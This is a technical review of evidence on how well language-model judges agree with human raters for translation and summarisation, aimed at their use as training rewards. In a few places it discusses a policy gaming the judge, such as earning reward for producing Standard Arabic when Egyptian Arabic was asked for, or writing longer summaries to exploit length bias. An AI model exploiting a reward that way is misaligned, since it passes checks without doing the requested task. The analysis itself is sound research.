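Claude 4's F1 of 77% for Egyptian Arabic is hardly better than a rater could get without seeing the translations, because catastrophic translations were so common. If 60% of translations are catastrophic, a rater who calls all of them catastrophic gets an F1 of 2 × 0.6 / 1.6, or 75%. A metric that doesn't use the translation scored 76%.

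Both judges did at least as well as the second annotator in Icelandic, where the wrong variety or script was not the main problem. They did worse than the annotator in the three languages where systems often produced the wrong variety, a mixture of languages or the wrong script. For Serbian, the error was using Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic. A few lines of code can detect that, but telling Egyptian from Standard Arabic requires a classifier trained on both.

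The Apple study also found that human annotators agreed with each other far more than any model agreed with them on Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with much less training text than Hindi. On Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, there was no agreement among the raters, human or model, so the ratings can't be used to tell how well the models judged translations.

A policy asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic could therefore receive a high reward for producing Standard Arabic, which is probably easier for the policy because its training data contained more of it. This matters in practice because training can make the policy regularly produce output in the wrong language.

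### Choosing between systems and choosing between translations

In the main WMT25 results, a judge's apparent reliability depends heavily on the question. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters, including 12 general-purpose language models with a simple prompt, on translations from about 20 systems per language pair.

The system-level measure was soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value for one system being better than the other, and the same test on the judge's scores gives a second. The pair's score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If they are 0.02 and 0.30, for example, the pair scores 0.72. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

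Segment-level agreement is how often the judge and the annotator agreed on which of two translations of the same passage was better, or that neither was. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Rater | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2, based on GPT-4.1 mini | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1, similarity in meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
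| chrF, character overlap with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Metric that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at choosing between translation systems, but it did worse at choosing between individual translations than chrF, which only counts shared characters. It also did slightly worse on that task than a metric that used neither the source nor the reference.

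Segment-level results matter more for training, because GRPO compares translations of the same passage. The test may be easier than the task in training, since its translations came from about 20 systems rather than a single policy.

The table doesn't prove that chrF would make a better reward than GPT-4.1, for two reasons. First, chrF and YiSi-1 had a human reference to compare with, and the general-purpose models didn't. Second, the measure counts a tie as an error unless the annotators also tied the pair. The metric that reads only the source text ties every pair, so its score of 0.193 means that the annotators tied only about 19% of pairs. A judge that gives many translations the same round number will therefore be marked wrong for most of its ties, which could explain how Claude 4 ranks systems so well and still gets 0.352. In GRPO, a tie doesn't show which output is better, but it doesn't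 favor the worse one either. The published averages don't separate ties from reversed preferences, and Lavie and colleagues say the result needs further analysis. They also say they deliberately chose difficult texts, with longer passages and more varied languages than in earlier years.

GEMBA-v2's result fits this explanation. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), GEMBA-v2 scores each translation ten times and combines the results. Averages of ten scores rarely tie exactly and have less random error than single scores. With this method, a smaller model overtook GPT-4.1 at segment level. Using it in training would take 80 calls to the judge for a group of eight outputs.

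WMT25 also gives some evidence that a metric ranks systems less accurately after developers train against it. Some competing systems had probably used COMET or a close relative in their training reward. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have done this, COMET-22's system-level accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. The metric that reads only the translation gained more, 0.112, although few developers would have trained against it. It may share COMET's weaknesses, because it uses the same underlying model and similar training data, but the smaller set of systems may also have been easier to rank.

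### Results for newer models

The WMT25 judges are now well over a year old, and newer ones do better. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report on translation models, reprints results from WMT26 for eight translation directions. Without a reference translation, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.736 and 0.735 at segment level, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF. They also led at system level, with 0.924 and 0.920, compared with 0.890 for chrF.

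These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. The new segment-level measure correlates differences between scores, so if annotators rate one translation 30 points above another, a good judge should also rate it much higher. WMT (2026) also changed the human ratings, to a contrastive version of ESA. But the choice of model clearly matters within the WMT26 results, because a judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 and ranked below chrF, as the 2025 models had. Its prompt may explain some of the gap.

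*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Russian company Yandex, looked more closely at how to prompt a judge and at who the human raters are. It used 300 English texts with two Russian translations each. Three professional linguists annotated every translation independently. The study used two of the linguists as the standard and compared all the other raters with them. These were the third linguist, the original WMT annotators, and "assessors", who were native Russian speakers with good English but no training in translation.

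| Rater | F1 for marked errors, % | Correct choice of better translation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Third professional linguist | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Assessors, seeing both translations | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Assessors, seeing one at a time | 37.7 | 65.0 |
| WMT annotators | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4, standard MQM prompt | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4, the researchers' best prompt | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Three models combined | 52.1 | 69.3 |

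With a good prompt and well-chosen examples, GPT-5.4 was slightly better than the third linguist at finding errors, but eight points worse at choosing the better translation, which is the skill that matters for a reward. Combining three models closed only part of that gap, although the combination matched the linguists when it ranked accuracy and fluency separately. A group of eight outputs contains 28 pairs, so a judge with 67% accuracy would get about nine of them wrong.

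A judge that detects errors better doesn't necessarily choose the better translation more often. In tests with the slightly older GPT-5.2, the most detailed prompt raised F1 for error detection to 39.3, from 31.4 with a prompt adapted from the MQM guidelines. But the model chose the better translation only 56.7% of the time with the detailed prompt, compared with 63.0% with the MQM prompt. Tuning a judge's prompt for error detection could therefore make the reward worse.

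### Reasoning before scoring

Letting the judge reason at length before it gives a score might also improve agreement. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, on WMT24 data for three language pairs. The reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in nearly half of the comparisons. They generally reasoned for as long about easy translations as about hard ones, and they marked errors in translations that annotators considered flawless. On an average of system-level and segment-level accuracy, R1 scored 68.8 and QwQ 68.3, about the same as the 68.9 scored by COMET-22, a far smaller model.

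Training helped more than extra reasoning. Zhan and colleagues trained QwQ on 11,960 short examples of reasoning built from human MQM annotations. Its score rose to 72.2 and its reasoning became about 35 times shorter, which cut the time to grade 1,000 translations from 12 minutes to 40 seconds. The largest remaining disagreements with annotators were again about minor errors. The poor results for untrained reasoning models may not apply to current ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched the best judges at WMT26 with a moderate amount of reasoning.

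### Unreliable human raters

When a language model and a human annotator disagree about a translation, the annotator may be wrong. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, marked 3.29 errors per passage in Chinese-to-English translations, while annotators marked 1.59. In the samples the researchers inspected, many of the extra errors were real. For example, annotators had not marked "The battery is working" as an error, though the original phrase means the battery is in use.

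The Yandex results also suggest that a judge could often disagree with WMT annotators and still be right. The annotators marked only 12.3% of the errors that professional linguists marked, though the linguists used a more detailed scheme than the annotators' ESA guidelines, which may explain part of the difference. Almaghout and colleagues also found an obvious problem in the human data for English to Hindi and English to Thai. The two human rounds agreed with each other no better than chance, and Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other.

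So low agreement doesn't prove that a judge is bad, but unreliable annotators also make it easy for a judge to look good in a comparison with people. Suppose one annotator is careful and the other gives random scores. Their alpha will be about 0. A judge that has an alpha of only 0.3 with the careful annotator and 0 with the other averages 0.15, which beats the human baseline even though the judge is poor. Almaghout and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, and it applies especially to the language pairs without English, where most of the models' wins occurred. For Egyptian Arabic, however, the annotators agreed almost perfectly and were following an explicit rule, so unreliable annotation can't explain the models' scores.

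Tencent's researchers argue for model judges because they score consistently. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators and a judge scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. The judge averages the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. The ten annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points, compared with 3.31 when the judge scored each translation ten times. But this compares scores from ten different people with repeated scores from one judge, which could give the same wrong score every time.

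In the same experiment, English translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard for accuracy. The judge chose the better of two translations 59.91% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, who averaged 54.7%, even though the standard was built from the annotators' own scores. It still disagreed with the standard on about four pairs in ten. Because its scores vary so little between runs, rerunning it would correct few of those mistakes, and the same ones would recur throughout training.

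## Agreement with human annotators on summaries

A summary has to leave out most of the source text, while a translation should preserve all of it. People who rate summaries therefore have to judge whether the summary gets the facts right and also which facts matter, and careful readers differ on which facts matter.

### What people rate

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, published a set of human ratings that many later studies of judges use. It covers 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

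- **Consistency**, often called faithfulness: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- **Relevance**, which overlaps with what other studies call coverage: the summary contains the important information and little else.
- **Coherence**: the sentences build on each other instead of forming a heap of facts.
- **Fluency**: each sentence is grammatical and properly formatted.

Three experts, who had all written about summarisation research, and five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated every summary. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then went back over their largest disagreements, this time seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise may be due to conformity, a risk Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

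Even after the second round, the experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence. Fabbri and colleagues attribute this to both criteria being subjective. A reader can check a name or a number against the article, but the article doesn't determine which facts a summary needs. Consistency and fluency may also have seemed easier to rate because most summaries did well on them. Nearly nine in ten expert ratings on these two criteria were a 5 (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025), so a judge has to find the few exceptions.

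The experts also rated the human-written reference summaries, which averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. The first three sentences of the article, copied out, scored higher, at 4.16 and 4.14. Many references in this collection string bullet points together or advertise other stories. The references in *Translate-R1* come from a different collection and may be better, but developers have good reason to check references before building a reward on them. The ratings also suggest that the filter in *Translate-R1* is stricter about copying than readers of news summaries are.

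### Early results with GPT-4

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, far above any earlier automatic method. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 produces a score of 4.4. These fractional scores seldom tie, which is useful in GRPO.

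A correlation of 0.514 was high for its time, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. The SummEval summaries come from systems released between 2017 and 2019, which made mistakes that current models rarely make. One summary ends a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera". A judge that can detect such errors may still be poor at ranking fluent summaries.

Newer judges, especially small ones, don't always reach G-Eval's correlation with human ratings. In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's scores had a Pearson correlation (which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks) of 0.41 with human ratings of relevance and 0.21 with ratings of coherence. GPT-4.1-nano's correlations were 0.20 for relevance and 0.35 for coherence. Telling the judges which text statistics to consider, such as readability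 indices, raised the correlations by at most 0.06.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared ratings from 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets, a collection they named JUDGE-BENCH. Three datasets contain news summaries. The table gives Cohen's kappa for QAGS, where people judged whether a summary was factually consistent, and rank correlations for the other two, averaged over four criteria.

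| Dataset | Summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 953 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| NewsRoom | 420 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | not given |

The upper bound is the average agreement between one randomly chosen rater and the combined rating of the group. GPT-4o came close to it on QAGS and NewsRoom. On NewsRoom, however, the bound is a poor measure of how well people agreed, because each rater's own score makes up a third of the group's average. Three raters with unrelated scores would still each correlate with that average at about 0.58. Alpha for the NewsRoom raters was only 0.11, which makes their ratings a weak standard for evaluating any judge.

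GPT-4o's result on SummEval is low partly because it gave no usable answer for about 13% of the ratings, and Bavaresco and colleagues filled these gaps with random scores. They also list SummEval and NewsRoom among the datasets that may have leaked into models' training data, which could have raised some of the correlations.

On the datasets with graded ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up. But the difference may come from the tasks, because the two groups mostly rated different material. Experts rated translations and chains of reasoning, for example, while non-experts rated news summaries and everyday dialogue.

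SummEval allows a fairer comparison because experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used it to test Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found the opposite pattern, measured by Pearson correlation.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | One expert and the other two | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
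| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.722 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.794 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

The judge did as well as a single expert on relevance, where the experts agreed least, but did far worse on consistency. The experts' agreement figures are probably too high, because they saw each other's scores before settling on their final ones.

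The judge's scores and the experts' ratings both hardly correlated with the crowdworkers' ratings. When Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. Yet differences between the 16 systems explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. A group of annotators can therefore agree well with each other and still give no information about which system writes better summaries. Narayanan does not identify why the two groups differed, but the experts' extra round of review may be part of the reason.

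Pooling such groups is risky. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which compares 17 open-weight judges with the SummEval raters, combines the ratings of all eight people in its main statistical model of summary quality. The two groups have so little in common that it's hard to know what quality the combined ratings measure. Developers who want to validate a judge first have to decide whose opinion to treat as true quality.

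### Unsupported claims and missing content

Judges vary widely in how well they detect unsupported claims. The kappa of 0.72 on QAGS is among the better results, but those summaries were only one sentence long. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three judges on SummaC, a set of datasets labelled by humans for factual consistency. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 3.1 averaged 59.1% in single runs and 61.4% by majority vote over three runs. If a judge with 59.1% accepts 80% of faithful summaries, it also accepts about 62% of unfaithful ones. Newer and larger models generally did better, though this depended heavily on the dataset.

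Breaking a summary into separate facts makes it easier for people and model judges to grade. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators checked 741 facts from meeting summaries and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the criterion. On completeness, the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed with them less on conciseness and faithfulness. The judge had extracted the facts itself, so this test couldn't reveal any it had missed.

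The result for completeness fits the findings of *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), in which three undergraduates scored coverage for 240 items. Correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.78. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.71, which the researchers call comparable to the lower end of human agreement. This comparison is too generous to the judge, because an average of three ratings has less random error than a single rating, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. With an average correlation of 0.76 between pairs, a fourth annotator as good as the others should correlate with their average at about 0.83.

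Agreement is much lower when raters have to mark the exact words that are wrong. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two human annotators with GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 in two annotation campaigns. Under the more lenient way of matching marks, the two people had an F1 of about 0.34 with each other in one campaign and 0.28 in the other. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.19 and 0.27 with one of the annotators. It also marked more errors (258 and 298) than the people did (between 144 and 176). Some of the additional marks may have been real errors that the annotators missed, as happened with GPT-4o's translation ratings, but the comparison can't show how many.

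### Other languages and specialist fields

Reliable human ratings can be hard to get in languages other than English. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first tried SummEval's four criteria and found almost no agreement between annotators, who struggled to tell the criteria apart. It therefore kept only coherence and consistency. It also had trouble finding enough raters, with only one crowdworker for Japanese. These are practical problems for projects like *Translate-R1*, which would need reliable human ratings in each language to validate their judge.

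Language model judges have done better than people on some specialist tasks with explicit criteria. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared both with an expert auditor's verdicts on 522 support cases. The criteria were whether the summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. A GPT-4o judge did better than the human annotators on almost every measure, even though each annotator verdict was the majority of three passes, and it was about 15 times faster. The result doesn't apply to general ratings of relevance, because these were yes-or-no questions with clear answers and a single auditor set the standard.

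The evidence from law is less direct. In *BriefMe* (2025), a study of legal brief writing, reviewers rated the quality of scores that a language model and several human assessors had given to summaries of legal arguments. The model's scores received an average rating of 4.6, while the assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. The study was small, and the model also wrote a justification for each score. Reviewers may find a well-written justification convincing even when the score is wrong.

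### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which a correlation doesn't show. The test can be used for summaries scored from 1 to 5. It needs at least three annotators and usually between 50 and 100 items that they have all rated.

1. The researcher sets one annotator aside and measures how far that person's score for a summary is from the scores of the others, using the root mean squared difference. The researcher then does the same for the judge's score. Suppose the annotators gave 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gave 4. With the first annotator set aside, the judge's distance from the remaining scores of 4 and 5 is 0.71, and the annotator's is 1.58, so the judge is closer.
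2. Repeating this for every summary gives two shares: how often the judge was at least as close as the annotator, and how often the annotator was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.
3. The researcher subtracts a margin, ε, from the annotator's share, because a judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share in a t-test, the judge beats that annotator.
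4. The researcher repeats the first three steps with each annotator set aside in turn, and corrects the results for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

With a margin of 0.2, a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Whether a judge passes depends largely on the margin. In an analysis of four models, almost none passed on any dataset with a margin below 0.05, and almost all passed with a margin above 0.3, except on SummEval.

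Calderon and colleagues applied the test to SummEval's three experts and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No model passed on the four criteria combined. On individual criteria, five models passed on coherence, three on relevance, only Mistral 7B on consistency, and none on fluency. The scores behind these results show why passing the test is different from being useful as a reward.

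| Judge and criterion | Correlation with experts | Experts beaten, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coherence | 0.47 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, fluency | 0.43 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, consistency | 0.62 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, consistency | 0.10 | 3 |

Mistral passed on consistency because it gave 97% of the summaries a 5, and the experts gave 89% of them a 5. GPT-4o gave only 34% a 5, so its scores were usually further from the experts' scores, although it was much better at telling good summaries from bad ones. GPT-4o would clearly be the better judge for GRPO, which is harmed by constant ties but not by uniformly low scores.

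Calderon and colleagues propose that giving more weight to summaries with rare scores, or replacing scores with ranks, would help. Adding four rated examples to the prompt also brought the judges' scores closer to the experts'. On samples of 100 items from all four criteria, GPT-4o-mini beat an average of 77% of the experts with the examples and none without them.

Low agreement between the annotators can make the test wrong in either direction. If the remaining annotators contradict each other, it is largely luck whether the judge or the excluded person is closer to them, so the test has little chance of reaching significance and a good judge can fail. But careless annotators are also easy to beat, as in the translation studies, so a mediocre judge can pass if there are enough items. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report human agreement alongside the result and,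 where it is low, to use a margin of 0.1 or less and collect more ratings. These steps make a mediocre judge less likely to pass, but if the ratings are poor, the judge is still being compared with a poor standard.

In many large datasets, different people rate different items, which makes it hard to test a judge by setting one annotator aside. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts this method by drawing several human ratings for each item and replacing one with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within these mixed groups is not significantly worse than within all-human groups. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

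### Several summaries of one article

GRPO compares several summaries of one article by the same policy, and none of these studies reports how well judges agree with people on that comparison. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, but they come from 16 systems, some much better than others. Scoring the better systems higher raises a judge's correlation with human annotators, and this source of agreement disappears when one policy writes all the summaries.

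The effect could be large. In Narayanan's analysis, differences between systems explained 32% to 45% of the variation in the judge's scores, a larger share than in the experts' ratings. Differences between articles, which GRPO also cancels out, explained another 13% to 18%, although chance alone would explain about 6%.

*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) comes closest to the comparison made in training because it reports GPT-4's correlation with human ratings separately for each system's 100 summaries. For Pointer Generator, a system from 2017, the rank correlations on the four criteria ranged from 0.41 to 0.45. But each summary was of a different article, so the agreement may partly reflect which articles were hard to summarise.

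GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from another system full marks for consistency. SummEval's experts gave that system an average of 4.96 out of 5, so GPT-4 was nearly always right, but it missed the few summaries with errors. A reward based on GPT-4's scores would not have penalized those errors in training.

Researchers could measure the missing figure by taking eight summaries per article from a policy in training, having people rate them, and calculating the judge's rank correlation with their ratings within each article. They would need at least two independent raters per summary, since people may also disagree about which of eight similar summaries is best.

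## Tests of judges on fixed outputs

Agreement with human annotators measures how often a judge is right, but doesn't identify the causes of its errors. To find those causes, researchers keep the outputs fixed and change one part of the judge's input, such as the reference answer, or add outputs with known flaws. These experiments take little compute because they involve no training, and a consistent change in the score can be attributed to whatever the researchers changed.

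### Judging with and without a reference answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six language models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Three analysts marked each answer right or wrong using a correct, human-written solution. Five of the six models then judged the same answers with no reference, with the judge's own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human-written solution as the reference.

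The results depended on whether the judge itself could answer the question. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts when the judge marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not: no reference | Could not: own reference | Could not: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
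| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, their verdicts without a reference were little better than chance, and a human-written reference raised kappa by between 0.47 and 0.65. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped little or not at all, as expected, since that answer was wrong. The pattern was the same when judges chose the better of two answers. GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had answered incorrectly was 0.30 without a reference and 0.83 with a human-written one.

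A reference helps because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. A judge that can't work out the area of a triangle can still detect that the answers 3 and 0 differ. Without a reference, it has to solve the problem or find a mistake in the reasoning, which Su and colleagues argue is as hard as locating the first wrong step. A reference can therefore make up for a weaker judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

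A translation judge already has the source text, which contains everything the translation should convey. A judge that reads both languages well should therefore gain much less from a reference, and the published results mostly fit this. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash scored translations into five languages, including Khmer and Javanese. Adding a reference changed its agreement with native speakers by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used texts full of culture-specific terms, a reference raised the rank correlation between the judge and human raters by 0.02 to 0.05 on each of five criteria. The largest gain was on fidelity, from 0.41 to 0.46. A reference helps more with such texts because it supplies an accepted rendering of a term the judge may not know.

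Zhan and colleagues gave four reasoning models the same WMT24 translations with the source text alone, a reference alone, or both. The table shows average accuracy over three language pairs.

| Judge | System level: source | System level: reference | System level: both | Segment level: source | Segment level: reference | Segment level: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 83.4 | 78.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 52.9 |
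| QwQ, 32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 70.8 | 78.3 | 72.2 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 58.3 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

At system level, the two small judges did better when given a reference without the source text, so that they didn't have to compare two languages. The large judges gained nothing from a reference. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the human ratings may explain part of this, because MQM annotators don't see a reference.

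The segment-level figures are less encouraging for using these judges in training. The accuracy measure treats small differences between scores as ties, with the cut-off chosen to give the highest accuracy. The value 51.5 recurs so often that it is almost certainly the accuracy of treating every pair as a tie. If so, the small judges gave no useful information about which of two translations was better, with or without a reference, and the large ones gave only a little.

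These results don't settle how much a reference helps with summaries. The judge can check accuracy against the article, but a reference also shows which facts one person chose to include.

### Errors in the reference

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that come with MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. GPT-4 had written the answers, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it should have been 3.

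They also gave the judges deliberately wrong references, which made the judges reject many more correct answers. A reference chosen at random from another question did not have this effect, presumably because it was obviously irrelevant. A reference with a small mistake can therefore be worse than none. References written by GPT-4o worked almost as well as human ones once people had verified them, so developers can save effort by checking model-written references instead of writing their own.

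Human translations contain errors too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's annotations from 2022 to 2024, in which professionals rated the human references alongside the competing systems. Depending on the language pair, the professionals marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, though many of the errors were minor matters of style. The reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three from 2024, where the references came second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Once a policy translates better than its references, a judge that rewards similarity to them will push it back towards weaker translations.

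A reference summary of a news article can also contain details that are missing from the text being summarized. The references in XL-Sum, which *Translate-R1* uses, are the short introductions at the top of BBC articles, and these can mention a name, an age or a number that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. If the policy is given only the rest, no faithful summary can include that detail. A judge that checks coverage against the reference will mark the faithful summary down and reward one that guesses the detail correctly.

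Even a perfect reference is only one of several good answers. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," where the proposal could be either man's. A human translator may have to choose one reading, or may choose one out of habit. A translation that keeps the ambiguity or chooses the other reading then differs from the reference without being wrong.

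Gain and colleagues measured how much three trained metrics depend on the reference. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source sentence or the reference with one from an unrelated example. COMET's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference, so the reference mattered about ten times as much as the source. The ratio was 1.5 for the newer XCOMET-XXL and 1.3 for MetricX-24. MetricX-24 relied more on the reference when translating into English, and about equally on the source and reference when translating out of it.

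An unrelated reference is an extreme test, and it would do limited harm in GRPO because all the outputs in a group would lose points. A correct reference does more damage when it happens to share its wording with one output in the group, because that output gains an advantage over equally good translations that use other words. The test by Gain and colleagues doesn't measure this effect, although a metric that relies heavily on the reference is probably more prone to it. Prompted judges may behave differently from COMET, since those in the study by Krumdick and colleagues largely disregarded unrelated references.

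### Length, order and the judge's own writing

Krumdick and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found that the length, order and tone of answers strongly influence judges. To test for length bias, a researcher can pad a summary with restatements of its own content and see whether its score rises. Comparing the scores of naturally long and short summaries is less informative, because the longer ones may deserve their higher scores. This makes GPT-4o's preference for the much longer summaries in *SERL* hard to interpret.

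Ou and colleagues present half of their pairs in reverse order to counter order bias. If a judge picks the first of two equally good translations 70% of the time, a translation that always comes first will win 70% of the comparisons. If the judge sees the pair in both orders, each translation wins half the time on average, although random errors remain. Inserted text can also affect the choice. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which reasoning models preferred the second answer more often when a short phrase suggesting second thoughts was placed between the two answers.

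Length bias is a more serious problem than order bias in training. A policy can learn to write longer summaries, but it cannot control where its output appears in the judge's prompt. If the pipeline assigns positions at random, order bias only adds noise.

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own writing by comparing each judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on other models' answers. On average, judges wrongly accepted more of their own bad answers than of other models', whatever reference they had. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference. A human reference reduced both types of error and narrowed the gap.

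A bonus for the judge's own style would cancel out in GRPO if all the outputs in a group shared that style. But the judges in this study gave pass-or-fail verdicts, so a bad output that passes gets the same reward as a good one. The bias is also harmful if only some outputs share the style, as when only some translations in a *Translate-R1* group come from the tool.

### Planted errors and copied text

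Kim and colleagues also tested how specific types of error in a reference affect scores. They added one type of error to each reference and left the translation unchanged, using 705 English segments, each translated into German, Chinese and Korean. Native speakers preferred the clean reference in 99.8% of the pairs they checked. The table shows how much worse the unchanged translations then scored on two trained metrics. XCOMET-XXL scores run from 0 to 1. MetricX-24-XXL gives higher numbers to worse translations, so its column shows the increase.

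| Change to the reference | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in 30% to 90% of the text | 0.326 | 8.10 |
| Parts replaced with untranslated source text | 0.368 | 9.56 |
| Whole text replaced with a translation into a third language | 0.176 | 0.78 |
| Whole text replaced with a neighbouring sentence | 0.463 | 7.11 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0.123 | 7.23 |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing a negation | 0.073 | 1.16 |

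Kim and colleagues count a fall in the score as a success, because it shows that the metric is sensitive to the worse reference. In a training reward the fall is also a problem, because an unchanged translation loses points for an error in the reference.

Reversing the meaning of the references had a small effect on both metrics, while typing errors that left the meaning intact had a large one. The metrics were probably responding to how much of the text had changed, and a negation changes only a word or two. If so, they would also penalize a translation too little for leaving out a "not". Both metrics also use the source text, which could have reduced the effect of the reversed meaning, but it should then have reduced the effect of the typing errors as well. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to plant the errors in the translations instead of the references.

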